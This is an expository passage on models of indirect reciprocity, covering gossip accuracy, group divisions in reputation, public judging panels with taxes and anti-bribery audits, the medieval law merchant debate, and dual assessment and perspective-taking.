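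They also found that listeners who believed everyone usually did better than listeners who ignored untrustworthy speakers. One possible reason is that a listener who ignores a widely believed story, even a false one, no longer shares the opinions of the people who judge him.

*What Matters Most in Supporting Cooperation* (2023) gives more support to ignoring liars, under different assumptions. In its simulation of 200 agents, some gossipers always tell the truth and others always report that the target defected. When listeners believe every report, truthful gossip sustains the initial level of cooperation and always-negative gossip destroys it. Cooperation can survive negative gossip if listeners keep two opinions of each person, one as a partner and one as a source. They then discount an unreliable source's reports but still cooperate with him. However, listeners in the model recognise a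 gossiper's motive with a set probability, and a real system would need some way to identify that motive.

### Checking with several sources

If one source in five is wrong about Bob, someone who asks three independent sources and follows the majority is wrong only about 10% of the time. But gossip makes sources less independent, and once most people have adopted the same false story, checking with more of them makes someone more likely to believe it. Suppose one person lies about Bob, 80% of the population believes the lie, and everyone else knows the truth. Someone who asks one person at random hears the lie 80% of the time, while someone who asks three and follows the majority believes it about 90% of the time.

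*Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* (Takács, Gross and colleagues, 2021) describes a related trade-off in social networks. A person can easily check a story with contacts who know each other, but contacts who don't are more likely to bring independent information.

Samu and Takács (2021), in *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation*, tested cross-checking in a laboratory experiment with 234 students in Budapest. In each round, participants played two Prisoner's Dilemmas, each with a different partner. From the sixth round, they could also send messages about other participants, using a happy, neutral or sad face, and rate their trust in each person from 0 to 100.

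To create a motive for lying, the experimenters gave each participant five fixed rivals. A participant gained 20 forints under high competition, or 2 under low competition, for every point by which their average rating exceeded the rivals' average, and lost the same amount for every point below it. For comparison, two players who cooperated with each other earned 1,500 forints each.

The experiment compared three rules for the second message in each round. In the control condition, the message could be about a new target. In the cross-checking condition, a participant could instead ask for a second report about the same target. In the "social bonding" condition, the person who had received the first message could send gossip back to its sender.

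Participants spoke worse of their rivals than of other people. The opportunity to cross-check removed this bias under low competition but not under high competition. It did not increase cooperation, which averaged 30.9% with cross-checking, 40.3% with social bonding and 41.8% in the control condition. Since each condition ran in only four sessions, some of the difference may come from the particular groups tested.

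The messages may explain why cross-checking did not help. With cross-checking, participants sent 74% of the messages they could have sent, compared with 95% in the control condition, and they were more reluctant to praise people with good ratings. They often received contradictory reports. The design also made them use their second message on someone they had already heard about, which reduced the number of people they could learn about.

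Even so, reputations were informative under all three arrangements, since others were more likely to cooperate with people who had cooperated more. Samu and Takács conclude that reliable reputations are not enough to sustain cooperation.

### Why people would gossip at all

Another question is why anyone would bother to inform others. Pan (2021), in *The Role of Gossip in the Evolution of Cooperation*, points out that gossip may benefit a population while disadvantaging the gossiper. Pan, Hsiao and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the evolution of gossip*, built on this work with an account in which gossipers benefit because others, to protect their own reputations, cooperate with them.

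In their simulation, each agent either gossips or does not, and also has one of six ways of treating partners. Besides unconditional cooperators and defectors, there are four conditional types:

- "Virtuous" agents cooperate with partners they expect to cooperate.
- "Exploitive" agents cooperate only with partners they believe they cannot easily take advantage of.
- "Opportunists" cooperate with gossipers and defect against everyone else.
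- "Reverse opportunists" do the opposite.

Agents first play a cooperation game, with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, and form beliefs about their partners' strategies. Gossipers then spread what they believe about others. Finally, agents update their strategies.

According to *Simulating Gossip as a Means of Conveying Information and Boosting Cooperation*, a summary from Stanford's CDDRL, 90% of agents eventually gossiped and 78% cooperated. Exploitive agents made up 57% of the population and opportunists 18%. Cooperation can be high with so many exploitive agents because widespread gossip leaves them few partners to exploit.

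The researchers also ran the model without letting agents manage their reputations. Gossip still informed agents, but gossipers received nothing in return and did not spread. Once agents could behave better towards gossipers, gossiping benefited the gossiper. Opportunists, who cooperate only out of self-interest, thus help to keep information flowing.

Stanford University (2024) reports that Gelfand's team found cooperation thrived only when the gossip was accurate. The mechanism suggests why, since people have no reason to behave well towards a gossiper who will condemn them whatever they do. The mechanism also requires people to know who gossips, so anonymous reports would weaken this incentive to inform others.

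### Correlation within and between groups

Accurate information can still fail to reach everyone. One can detect this by calculating ρ separately for pairs of observers from the same group (the within-group correlation) and pairs from different groups (the between-group correlation). If there are two large groups of equal size that approve of the same share of people, the overall ρ is the average of these two correlations.

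Nakamura and Masuda (2012), in *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity*, model groups that each rely on one observer. All the observers see every act, but they make assessment errors independently, and each shares verdicts only with their own group. Everyone uses the same assessment rule, helps only people they regard as good, and ignores which group a person belongs to.

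Take two equal groups, A and B, that use Stern Judging with μ = 0.02, and let people meet at random across the whole population. A donor from A acts on A's shared opinion of the recipient, so A approves of him unless its observer errs. B approves only if it agrees with A about the recipient, apart from errors. In the long run, the groups hold these opinions:

| People judged | Good in A's eyes | Good in B's eyes | Good in both |
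|---|---|---|---|
| Members of A | 98% | 50% | 49% |
| Members of B | 50% | 98% | 49% |

In each row, the last figure is the product of the other two, so the two groups' opinions are independent. The within-group correlation is 1 and the between-group correlation is 0. Pooling the members of A and B before the calculation changes the between-group correlation to −0.30, because each group thinks better of its own members.

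Donors help 98% of recipients from their own group but only 50% from the other. The overall figures still look adequate, with h = 0.74, h_G = 0.83 and ρ = 0.35. This ρ is more than three times the minimum for Stern Judging at b/c = 5. With b = 5 and c = 1, residents earn 2.96 and a rare defector earns 1.35. A designer who saw only the overall figures might add more gossip within each group, where people already agree completely.

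The overall test can also miss an invader who treats the two groups differently. For Stern Judging at this error rate, the test requires b/c to be above 1.57. Suppose b is 2 and c is 1, which passes the test, and Alice, a member of A, considers whether to help another member of A whom she likes. Her own group will approve, but B is equally likely to like or dislike the recipient, so on average her help earns her nothing there. Her expected reward is 0.96b/2, or 0.96, which is less than the cost of 1.

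If Alice refuses everyone in her own group and discriminates normally among members of B, she earns 0.76, while residents earn 0.74. She benefits from helping the members of B she likes, because A shares her opinion of them and B nearly always thinks well of its own members. Residents earn more than this deviant only if b/c exceeds about 2.08.

### How much a division costs

Under Stern Judging, members of another group have a 50% chance of a good reputation, however often the groups meet. If donor and recipient belong to the same group with probability θ, the cooperation rate is about (1 + θ)/2 when errors are rare. With θ = 0.9, donors help about 95% of the time. A high overall cooperation rate may therefore mean only that people rarely meet outsiders.

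More groups make matters worse. The table applies Nakamura and Masuda's result to equal groups whose members meet at random, with μ = 0.02.

| Groups | Overall ρ | Cooperation rate | b/c needed to keep out defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 98% | 1.04 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 74% | 1.57 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 66% | 2.10 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 60% | 3.17 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 55% | 5.82 |

Simple Standing limits the damage because both groups approve of help to anybody. With two groups, random meetings and μ = 0.02, about 98% of people have a good reputation in their own group and 94% in the other. The two groups' opinions are again nearly uncorrelated, but they disagree about only 8% of people, compared with 50% under Stern Judging. The remaining danger is again unconditional cooperators, who can invade if b/c is above 1/(1 − θ), which is 2 when θ is one half and 5 when θ is 0.8.

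Favouritism does not require prejudice when each group keeps its own opinions of individuals. It arises even if people judge insiders and outsiders by the same standard. *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation* (Masuda, 2012) presented an earlier model in which people judged outsiders by the reputation of their whole group. In that model, favouritism lasted only if people applied different standards to insiders and outsiders.

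Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin (2022), in *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment*, found a similar loss in a model where each group judges a separately chosen act and 2% of intended gifts fail. Under Stern Judging, the average share of good opinions fell from 0.93 with one group to 0.71 with two. When a gift's benefit was twice its cost (b/c = 2), cooperation could survive with two groups, but three or more seriously harmed it.

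They then let people meet outsiders less often than members of their own group. This raised the average reputation and made defectors easier to keep out, so under strong isolation Stern Judging could support up to five groups. But wherever group membership affected payoffs, a rare player who avoided outsiders more than the residents did could invade, unless meetings with outsiders offered larger rewards. Isolation can thus protect cooperation within each group while removing the contacts that might have revealed the disagreement.

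A division may also disappear if people can change groups. When both groups use the same rule, the larger one usually grows until it absorbs the other, because its members share their opinions with more of the population and so waste less help on people who will not return it. A group that uses Stern Judging can often win against a group that uses another rule, even when it starts as the minority. Kessinger and colleagues found these results in a model where everyone already discriminates. Anyone who finds two groups in rough balance should therefore check whether membership is fixed or the division is still changing.

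### When reputation contradicts experience

People often have their own evidence about those closest to them. *A model of local and global reciprocity* (Kawakatsu, Murase and colleagues, 2026) combines small neighbourhoods, whose members see how their neighbours act, with a large population of strangers known only by reputation. Everyone in the model agrees on the public reputations, so it does not cover groups with opposing views. But it addresses how to treat a neighbour whose reputation conflicts with how he has acted in the neighbourhood.

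In the basic version, players use tit-for-tat with neighbours, copying their latest local act, and help only strangers with good reputations. Observers use Image Scoring, which cannot stabilise cooperation through reputation alone, but local games can make up for this. An unconditional cooperator keeps his neighbours cooperating, which improves their public reputations. These neighbours then receive more help from strangers while still refusing strangers with bad reputations, so they can earn more than he does. A defector ends cooperation in his neighbourhood, which also damages his neighbours' reputations, so defectors are easier to resist when local games are rare.

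For neighbourhoods of two, some balance of local and global games keeps out both types if

b/c > 1/[(1 − 2μ)(1 − ε)]

where ε is the probability that an intended gift fails. With both error rates at 10%, the threshold is 1.39. Larger neighbourhoods make stability harder to achieve. The criterion is also a local one: it asks whether the invader earns less than his neighbours, and an unconditional cooperator may still earn more than residents elsewhere.

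The researchers then let players use both kinds of information about a neighbour. Cooperation was highest when players helped anyone who had cooperated in his latest local game or had a good public reputation, and lowest when they required both. In most cases, overlooking a neighbour's bad local act raised cooperation more than overlooking his bad reputation. But with neighbourhoods of two and error rates of 20%, the most forgiving strategy could not keep out both types of invader at any balance of local and global games, though it could with neighbourhoods of three.

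### Checks to run

Researchers can find lies by comparing messages with recorded acts. They can measure how often speakers report a refusal when the target helped, and how often they report help when the target refused, then separate the results by the speaker's relationship to the target. If speakers misreport 3% of helpful acts by strangers and 12% of those by rivals, random noise is unlikely to explain the difference.

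Opinions need a separate check, because people may believe a false story that they never repeat. For each opinion, a researcher can apply the observer's assessment rule to the recorded act, using the observer's own opinion of the recipient, and compare the result with the opinion the observer holds. Some mismatches will arise without any lying, because the observer may have adopted the view of someone who thought differently of the recipient. Tracing an opinion back to the person who originally saw the act distinguishes these cases from lies.

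The share of matches can mislead in the same way as raw agreement. In the population where gossip gave ten defectors good reputations and ten helpful people bad ones, opinions match conduct for 80 people out of 100. But the correlation between opinion and conduct is (0.80 − 0.81)/0.09, or −0.11, so the opinions identify defectors slightly less well than chance would.

To find divisions, calculate the correlation for each pair of groups, I and J:

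1. For each person judged, find the share of I's members who consider him good and the share of J's members who do, leaving out his opinion of himself.
2. Average each share over the people judged, which gives h_I and h_J.
3. Multiply the two shares for each person and average the products. Call the result m_IJ.
4. Calculate ρ_IJ = (m_IJ − h_I·h_J)/√[h_I(1 − h_I)h_J(1 − h_J)].

The earlier formula for h_G applies to two observers from the same group. It is best calculated separately for each group of people being judged, because pooling the groups turned a correlation of 0 into −0.30 in the example. If either group approves of nearly everyone, the rate of disagreement is also worth reporting.

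The stability conditions need the same treatment. For each combination of donor's and recipient's group, let p be the probability that a random observer from the whole population considers the recipient good, given that the donor does. Under Stern Judging, p then replaces h_G in the earlier condition:

b(1 − 2μ)(2p − 1) > c

In the two-group example, the required b/c is 2.08 for recipients from the donor's own group, where p is 0.75, and 1.06 for recipients from the other group, where p is 0.99. The condition for recipients whom the donor considers bad has the same form, with p calculated for those recipients and the inequality reversed.

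## Handing judgement to a public institution

A single institution that judges everybody can end disagreement between groups as well as between individuals. Residents in the two-group example earned 2.96 for one turn as donor and one as recipient. If both groups accepted the verdicts of a single judge with the same error rate, residents would earn 3.92.

Radzvilavicius and colleagues model the institution as a panel of K members who publish opinions and have no other power. They cannot fine anyone or force anyone to help. One round runs as follows:

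1. Each player meets every other player once as donor. Those who follow the panel help people with a good broadcast reputation and refuse the rest.
2. For each donor, each panel member picks one of his games at random and applies the assessment rule, using the recipient's broadcast reputation. The member errs with probability μ.
3. If enough members approve of the donor, the panel broadcasts that he is good. Otherwise it broadcasts that he is bad.

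A strict panel requires all its members to approve, while a tolerant one requires only a single approval.

Suppose the panel wrongly declares Bob bad. Alice follows the broadcast and refuses to help him. The panel judges her using the same broadcast about Bob, so under Simple Standing or Stern Judging it approves of her refusal. Charlie also follows the broadcast, so he thinks well of her too. Bob loses a round of help, but nobody else suffers. Followers all agree with one another, so ρ among them is 1 however often the panel errs.

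Panel members may still vote differently on Bob. This does no harm as long as they all use the broadcast rather than their own votes to judge the next person who meets him. Otherwise, the panel would have the same disagreements as under private assessment.

### Panel size and strictness

The table gives the share of people with a good broadcast reputation when everyone is a discriminator and follows the panel. The values come from the model's formulas with μ = 0.02, assuming that no intended gift fails.

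| Assessment rule | One judge | Two members, strict | Two members, tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging or Simple Standing | 98% | 96% | 99.96% |
| Image Scoring or Shunning | 50% | 0.04% | 99.96% |

Under Image Scoring and Shunning, if a discriminator refuses to help a bad person, any panel member who picks that game judges him bad. With a strict panel, one such verdict is enough to give him a bad reputation, and bad reputations spread to almost everyone. With a tolerant panel, he keeps his good reputation if, as is likely, the other member has picked a game in which he helped.

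Radzvilavicius's team simulated how strategies evolve among 50 players with b = 5 and c = 1. Intended gifts failed 2% of the time, and panel members erred in 2% of assessments. Discriminators competed with unconditional cooperators and defectors for 10,000 generations, and the researchers averaged cooperation over the second half of 2,500 runs. Strict panels produced the most cooperation under Stern Judging and Simple Standing, while tolerant panels produced the most under Image Scoring and Shunning. The best panel always had more than one member, but two were usually enough. With a tolerant panel, Shunning reached as much cooperation as Stern Judging.

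Radzvilavicius and colleagues suggest that strictness helps Stern Judging by keeping defectors in check, but based on the payoffs, unconditional cooperators appear to be the greater danger. The table applies the formulas to rare players among Stern Judging discriminators, again assuming that no gifts fail.

| Player | One judge | Two members, strict | Two members, tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminates, like the residents | 3.92 | 3.84 | 4.00 |
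| Always helps | 3.80 | 3.44 | 4.00 |
| Refuses one person in ten at random | 3.44 | 2.74 | 4.03 |
| Never helps | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

Defectors do badly under all three panels. Unconditional cooperators lose 0.40 compared with residents under the strict panel but almost nothing under the tolerant one. Under the tolerant panel, they can therefore replace discriminators by chance and leave the population open to defectors.

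The third row shows that a player can exploit a tolerant panel. Because the panel excuses an occasional refusal, he can raise his payoff by sometimes refusing to help and still keep his good reputation. The simulations could not reveal this loophole because they included no player who did this. Larger tolerant panels make the problem worse. With five members, the random helper with the highest payoff refuses about 45% of people and still has a good reputation 98% of the time.

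The same forgiveness explains how Image Scoring can resist unconditional cooperators here, although it fails the α conditions at every level of correlation. Those conditions assume that each verdict depends on a single act. When a tolerant panel combines two acts, discriminating yields a higher payoff than helping everyone, but the advantage is tiny, and players who refuse to help a few people at random can invade.

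Two changes would narrow the loophole under Stern Judging. All members could judge the same act, so that a tolerant panel forgives their errors but not the donor's refusals. Alternatively, the panel could require two approvals out of three. With that rule, if the three members pick different games, refusing help benefits a player only if they refuse fewer than about 2.6% of people, and the panel wrongly condemns only about 0.1% of discriminators.

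### When people follow the broadcast

These results assume that everyone already follows the panel. Radzvilavicius and colleagues also started with 50 discriminators who judged privately, then switched one of them to following the panel's broadcast. Players copied whichever way of judging earned more. If the choice made no difference, following the broadcast would take over in one run out of 50.

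Under Stern Judging, followers of a strict panel took over far more often than expected by chance, while followers of a tolerant one rarely did. Under Image Scoring, followers of a single judge had no advantage, but followers of tolerant panels with two or more members spread readily. Under Simple Standing, followers of large panels had an advantage unless the panels were extremely strict. Under Shunning, the results stayed close to chance.

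When nearly everyone judges privately, the first follower of a strict panel gains by helping fewer people. Under Stern Judging, private assessors consider each person good half the time, however that person behaves. Each panel member also approves of half the population, so a strict panel of two approves of a quarter. With b = 5 and c = 1, its first follower receives help half the time but helps only 25% of people, which earns him 2.25, compared with 2 for private assessors. The first follower of a tolerant panel helps 75% of people and earns 1.75. Agreement becomes the main benefit only once there are enough other followers to reward it.

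To find the correlation under partial adherence, let f be the share of people who follow the panel and g the share of people whom it calls good. Under Stern Judging, the opinions of private assessors are independent of the broadcast and of one another, so only pairs of followers have correlated opinions. The share of good opinions is h = fg + (1 − f)/2, and

ρ = f² × g(1 − g)/[h(1 − h)]

For a single judge with μ = 0.02, g is 0.5 + 0.48f. Because everyone discriminates, h is again the cooperation rate.

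| Share who follow | ρ | Cooperation rate | A follower earns | A private assessor earns | A rare defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| 25% | 0.06 | 53% | 2.48 | 2.00 | 2.36 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 62% | 2.96 | 2.00 | 1.92 |
| 75% | 0.38 | 77% | 3.44 | 2.00 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 0.52 | 89% | 3.73 | 2.00 | 0.63 |
| 100% | 1 | 98% | 3.92 | 2.00 | 0.20 |

If one person in ten ignores the broadcast, the correlation falls to about half. A measured correlation of 0.52 could therefore mean that everyone agrees moderately or that most people agree completely, and a designer should check which. Followers earn more than defectors once about 21% of people follow, but private assessors do so only above about 47%. Between these thresholds, defectors can still replace private assessors, although followers outperform both.

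The last row shows why people keep following the institution's judgements once everyone does. Someone who returns to his own judgement disagrees with everyone else about many people, so he refuses to help some who have good reputations and loses his own.

### What the institution is worth

Judging takes work, and somebody has to pay for it. In Kessinger and Plotkin (2024), in *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation*, everyone owes the institution a tax. The most that people would rationally pay is the difference between what they earn with the institution and without it. Under Stern Judging with private assessment, defectors take over and everyone earns nothing. With one judge, discriminators help each other in a share 1 − μ of games. The largest tax worth paying is therefore

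T = (b − c)(1 − μ)

With b = 5, c = 1 and μ = 0.02, T is 3.92. People who paid all of it would be no better off than in a population of defectors, so T is the upper limit on the tax. If the institution collects a fraction r of T, a taxpayer keeps (1 − r)T. At r = 0.1, he pays 0.39 and keeps 3.53.

The most that people should pay for the institution is lower where they can already cooperate without it. Two groups that each agree internally earn 2.96, so a common judge is worth at most 0.96 to them. A population whose gossip produces 94% cooperation earns 3.76 and should pay at most 0.16 more than it saves on gossip. Kessinger and Plotkin point out that societies with working local arrangements will fund a central institution less generously, which also makes the institution's members cheaper to corrupt.

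### Catching people who do not pay

The institution can collect the tax without force. It audits each person with probability δ per round and gives anyone it catches evading the tax a bad reputation. Other players then refuse to help the evader, which saves them c.

Evaders who otherwise behave well are harder to deter. According to Kessinger and Plotkin, discriminators who evade the tax cannot invade if δ exceeds r, so a tax at 10% of the maximum requires auditing 10% of people. This is somewhat more than necessary, because a caught evader loses the help of others but still bears the cost of helping them. Once that cost is counted, δ only has to exceed r(b − c)/b, or 8% in the example.

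Defectors who evade the tax are less of a problem, because refusing to help already gives them bad reputations. Even without audits, they could invade in this example only if the tax took more than 95% of the maximum.

The punishment depends on everyone treating the evader as bad. *Indirect reciprocity undermines indirect reciprocity destabilizing large-scale cooperation* (Schnell and Muthukrishna, 2024) models people who belong to a small group inside a larger one and have a reputation in each. In the model, reputation in the small group can undermine cooperation in the large one, even when the large one offers higher payoffs. For example, a man whose neighbours admire him for keeping his money in the village may not care much if an institution in the capital judges him to be bad.

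### Why a poorly paid judge is cheap to bribe

A defector could also bribe panel members for a good reputation. Kessinger and Plotkin assume that an auditor checks each panel member with probability β per round, and that a member caught taking bribes keeps the bribe but loses his salary. The smallest bribe he will accept is therefore β times his salary.

The members share the whole tax revenue, so in a population of N each earns NrT/K. A defector who bribes all K members every round pays βNrT in total. He then always has a good reputation, never helps and pays no tax, which earns him b − βNrT. Taxpayers do better if

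βN > 1 + (b/T − 1)/r

The table applies this to a population of 1,000 with one judge.

| Tax as a share of the maximum | A taxpayer keeps | Judge's salary | Smallest bribe at β = 1% | Audit probability needed (β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.88 | 39 | 0.39 | 2.9% |
| 10% | 3.53 | 392 | 3.92 | 0.38% |
| 25% | 2.94 | 980 | 9.80 | 0.21% |
| 50% | 1.96 | 1,960 | 19.60 | 0.16% |

At the lowest tax, a judge who is audited once in a hundred rounds can expect to lose 0.39 by accepting a bribe. A defector can easily pay that out of the 5 he receives for his good name. At ten times the tax, the bribe would cost him 3.92 and leave him with 1.08, far less than a taxpayer keeps. But a higher tax also gives people more reason to evade it. Raising the tax rate r from 10% to 50% cuts the necessary audits of the judge by more than half, but the share of taxpayers who must be audited rises fivefold.

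Kessinger and Plotkin interpret βN as comparing how fast auditors catch corrupt members with how fast bribery spreads by imitation. But N enters the formula through the revenue, because more taxpayers mean a higher salary. If the institution paid a fixed wage, adding taxpayers would not protect it from bribery in this way.

Panel size also does not affect the total bribe if the briber has to pay every member, because each of K members earns 1/K of what a sole member would. On a tolerant panel, one approval is enough, so the briber pays only one member and the total falls to 1/K of that amount.

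Kessinger and Plotkin also consider defectors who evade the tax and bribe only if an audit catches them. In the 10% example, these defectors can gain only if audits catch more than about 69% of evaders, because otherwise their refusals to help usually give them a bad reputation before an audit catches them. A discriminator who evades the tax and bribes when caught is more dangerous, because he has a good reputation anyway and seldom needs to pay a bribe. To deter him, δβN must exceed roughly 1. With 1,000 people and δ = 20%, β has to be a little above 0.5%, which is more than the table requires.

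All these thresholds assume that bribers are rare. If an audit is no more likely to catch a judge who takes three bribes than one who takes a single bribe, three defectors can split the price of one bribe. At a 10% tax and β = 1%, each would pay 1.31 and earn 3.69, more than the 3.53 that a taxpayer keeps. An auditor should therefore check a sample of individual verdicts, so that the risk of discovery grows with each verdict a judge sells.

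### The medieval law merchant

Economists had studied institutions of this kind long before these models. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) propose that merchants from distant towns could trust each other when no state enforced their contracts because a private judge, the law merchant, kept records of unpaid judgments.

In their model, traders never meet the same partner twice. Before a trade, each can pay the judge to learn whether the other has an unpaid judgment. If both have asked and neither has an unpaid judgment, they trade honestly. A trader who is cheated can pay to appeal to the judge, who awards damages. Nobody can force the cheat to pay, but if he doesn't, the debt goes on his record and later partners refuse to deal with him.

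In one of their numerical examples, honest trade earns each side 1 and cheating earns 7. Asking the judge costs a third of the profit from a trade, and an appeal costs 3. Half of any payment is lost in transfer, so a cheat must pay 6 for his victim to receive the 3 that covers the appeal. Despite these costs, the system works if traders value each future trade at 90% or more of the one before, because access to future trade is then worth at least the 6 a cheat must pay.

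The main similarity to the panel is that the judge only supplies information and the other traders carry out the punishment. Two of the questions above have different answers here. A trader who doesn't consult the judge cannot appeal to him, and his partners cheat him, so following the institution is in the trader's own interest. Consultation fees pay for the institution's upkeep, so it needs no tax and no audits of those who would owe one.

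In other respects the comparison is only approximate. The judge sees no trades himself and relies on victims to report them. He never errs, and a cheat can clear his name by paying what he owes. Milgrom and colleagues consider a judge who threatens to invent an unpaid judgment against an honest trader unless the trader pays him. In one equilibrium, traders refuse because anyone who pays once expects to face the same demand again, and the judge gains nothing and loses a fee. Milgrom and colleagues leave open the case they regard as hardest, in which a cheat pays the judge to hide a real judgment. Kessinger and Plotkin analyse this kind of bribery.

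Historians dispute that trade ever depended on such judges. *The Medieval Law Merchant* (Kadens, 2015) calls the story a myth and argues that local governments protected merchants' legal rights. The earlier *Order within Law, Variety within Custom* (Kadens, 2004) argues that merchant customs might not have succeeded without police power behind them. The main example in the 1990 paper is the Champagne fairs, the great markets of the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie) concludes that public institutions enforced contracts there. Milgrom and colleagues also mention that the fairs controlled who could enter and locked up merchants caught cheating.

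The law merchant is therefore better evidence that such a system could work than that one actually worked. The International Criminal Court, one of Kessinger and Plotkin's examples, is closer to a panel that only publishes verdicts. It issues arrest warrants but has no police force of its own, so it depends on member states to carry them out.

### When everyone receives the wrong verdict

Under Stern Judging, errors that a public institution broadcasts do less harm than errors observers make separately, but they are harder to notice. When observers judge separately, people who disagree with a false opinion of Bob give others a reason to check it, but this disagreement disappears when everyone adopts the institution's opinion.

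People may also keep following a bad institution. With b = 5 and c = 1, followers of a judge who gets 30% of verdicts wrong still earn 2.8, compared with 2.1 for a defector and 2 for someone who judges privately. Defectors can invade only when the error rate reaches 40%. Cooperation can therefore survive an incompetent judge, but this also makes widespread trust in a reputation system poor evidence of its accuracy.

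Favouritism is similarly hard to detect. If the judge always calls the same tenth of the population good and these people stop helping, they earn 4.5, while everyone else's payoff falls from 3.92 to 3.43. Yet h is still 0.98 and ρ is still 1, as under an honest judge. Comparing the verdicts on each group with its recorded acts would reveal the bias.

A panel can correct its members' separate errors, but it protects less well against capture unless its voting rule is well chosen. One hostile member can ruin anyone's reputation on a strict panel, where a single bad vote is enough to condemn, and one corrupt member can clear anyone on a tolerant panel, where a single good vote is enough to acquit. If the panel has three members and decides by majority, either abuse requires two of them.

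Another option, proposed by Mun and colleagues, is to average everyone's assessments. Each individual can then change a reputation only slightly, but Stern Judging no longer sustains cooperation when ratings are graded.

People who distrust a verdict also need a way to contest it. If they act on their own views instead, they lose their reputation among those who follow the institution, and if many do so, disagreement returns. An appeal to a second panel avoids both problems, because everyone still acts on the same verdict once the appeal is over.

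People can also leave for a rival institution. Ogilvie reports in *Medieval Champagne Fairs* that the fairs flourished while rulers served all merchants, and that business moved elsewhere when the rulers served only privileged groups. With such competition, institutions that show favouritism lose users, who don't have to return to private judgement. Competition works best if each institution serves a separate market. If two institutions independently judge the same population and each is followed by half of it, the problem of two gossiping groups returns, even if both institutions are honest.

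## Coping with disagreement when observers share no information

People can cooperate almost fully even if they never see the same act, never talk to one another and have no institution to consult. In *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes*, Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2024) found that more than 99.8% of opinions can be good if each observer looks at two of a person's acts and overlooks a single bad one. They argue that gossip and institutions depend on communication and trust, which may be lacking, whereas records of people's acts are now plentiful, especially on social media.

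Observers can cope with disagreement in several ways without exchanging opinions. Dual assessment, in which witnesses judge the recipient as well as the donor, correlates their opinions. In perspective-taking, observers judge a donor by the donor's own view of the recipient, though their opinions remain uncorrelated. Other methods, such as looking at several acts, keeping a graded score or forgiving at random, are meant to limit the harm when observers disagree.

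### Judging the recipient as well as the donor

Tham's team uses a rule it calls "recipient image scoring", in which observers judge a recipient good if the donor helps them and bad if the donor refuses. Discriminators refuse only people they consider bad, so the rule spreads the donor's opinion of the recipient to every witness.

The effect is easiest to see under Stern Judging, where watching the same acts normally produces no correlation. Suppose everyone watches every act, judges the donor by Stern Judging and the recipient by recipient image scoring, and errs with probability μ in each judgement. Let d again be the probability that two observers disagree about a random person, and let e = 2μ(1 − μ). In his latest game, that person was equally likely to be the recipient or the donor. If he was the recipient, two witnesses disagree about him only if exactly one of them erred. If he was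 the donor, any disagreement about his recipient carries over to him as before. This gives

d = ½e + ½[d(1 − e) + (1 − d)e]

and so d = 2e/(1 + 2e). With μ = 0.02, observers disagree about 7% of people instead of 50%.

The table extends the calculation to smaller audiences in a very large population, with b = 5 and c = 1.

| Who sees each act | ρ | Cooperation rate | A resident earns | Always helps | Never helps |
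|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.62 | 89% | 3.58 | 3.32 | 0.68 |
| Half the population | 0.29 | 67% | 2.68 | 2.28 | 1.72 |
| One observer | about 0 | 50% | 2.00 | 1.50 | 2.50 |

The last row shows why these results are compatible with Murase and Hilbe's remark that their instability theorem also covers dual updates. If only one person sees Alice refuse Bob, only that observer adopts her opinion of Bob, and everyone else keeps their own. In a population of N people this makes ρ about 1/N, so opinions are practically independent and the theorem applies. If many people see the refusal, they all adopt the same opinion, as if they had all heard gossip from Alice. Dual assessment can therefore replace gossip, but it still needs several witnesses to the same act.

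The remark refers to norms from *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates* (Murase and Hilbe, 2023), which extended the leading eight to rules that also judge the recipient. The paper assumed public assessment, so there was no disagreement for judging the recipient to reduce.

All 61 stable, cooperative norms in the search that Kobe University reports include some form of dual update, but a norm can be stable without one. Simple Standing judges only donors, and it is stable when everyone watches and the benefit of help is less than about twice its cost.

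Anyone who programs dual assessment must decide which opinion to update first. In the calculation above, witnesses judge the donor by their opinion of the recipient before the act. If they updated the recipient first, witnesses using Stern Judging would approve of every donor. A recipient who had just been refused help would already count as bad, so the refusal would look justified, even if it came from a defector.

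Under this method, observers also blame people for how others treat them. When Alice refuses Bob by mistake, people who thought well of him now condemn both of them. Other donors then refuse Bob too, and the witnesses approve. On average he has one more turn as recipient before he next acts as a donor and can restore his reputation, so he typically loses a second benefit. In the example where everyone watches, nobody is a defector, yet 11% of opinions are bad. More than half of these are about people whom observers last judged as recipients.

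Tham warns that the same tendency could contribute to exclusion and bullying, and says researchers still need to find out whether people form opinions this way. Her team does not consider gossip or institutions obsolete, and suggests that all these mechanisms may have evolved together.

### Judging by the donor's view of the recipient

Charlie can also avoid condemning Alice unfairly, without changing his mind about Bob, by judging her according to her opinion of Bob instead of his own. Radzvilavicius and colleagues call this empathy and define E as the probability that an observer judges a donor by the donor's view of the recipient. At E = 0 observers use only their own views, and at E = 1 the model is mathematically equivalent to public assessment.

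In their model, each observer of a donor sees a different act, so discriminators' opinions of one another stay independent for any E. But perspective-taking reduces the probability that an observer judges a donor by a view the donor does not share, from 2h(1 − h) to 2h(1 − h)(1 − E). In the single-source gossip model, the reduction factor was 1 − Q² instead of 1 − E, because both the donor and the observer had to consult the source. Here only the observer has to adopt someone else's view, so E has the same effect as a consultation probability of Q = √E.

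Under Stern Judging with b/c = 5 and μ = 0.02, discriminators are stable against unconditional cooperators and defectors once E exceeds 0.107, which corresponds to a Q of 0.33. Cooperation reaches 94% when E is about 0.63.

The correlation ρ remains zero throughout, so anyone who measured only opinions would wrongly conclude that this system could not work. In the α conditions, E + (1 − E)h_G should replace h_G, and (1 − E)h_B should replace h_B. When opinions are independent, these two expressions differ by E, so E takes the place of ρ.

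In simulations with 100 players, Stern Judging produced the most cooperation when observers often took the donor's perspective (high E), but Image Scoring and Simple Standing did better when observers rarely did (low E). Perspective-taking makes no difference to Image Scoring, which ignores the recipient's reputation.

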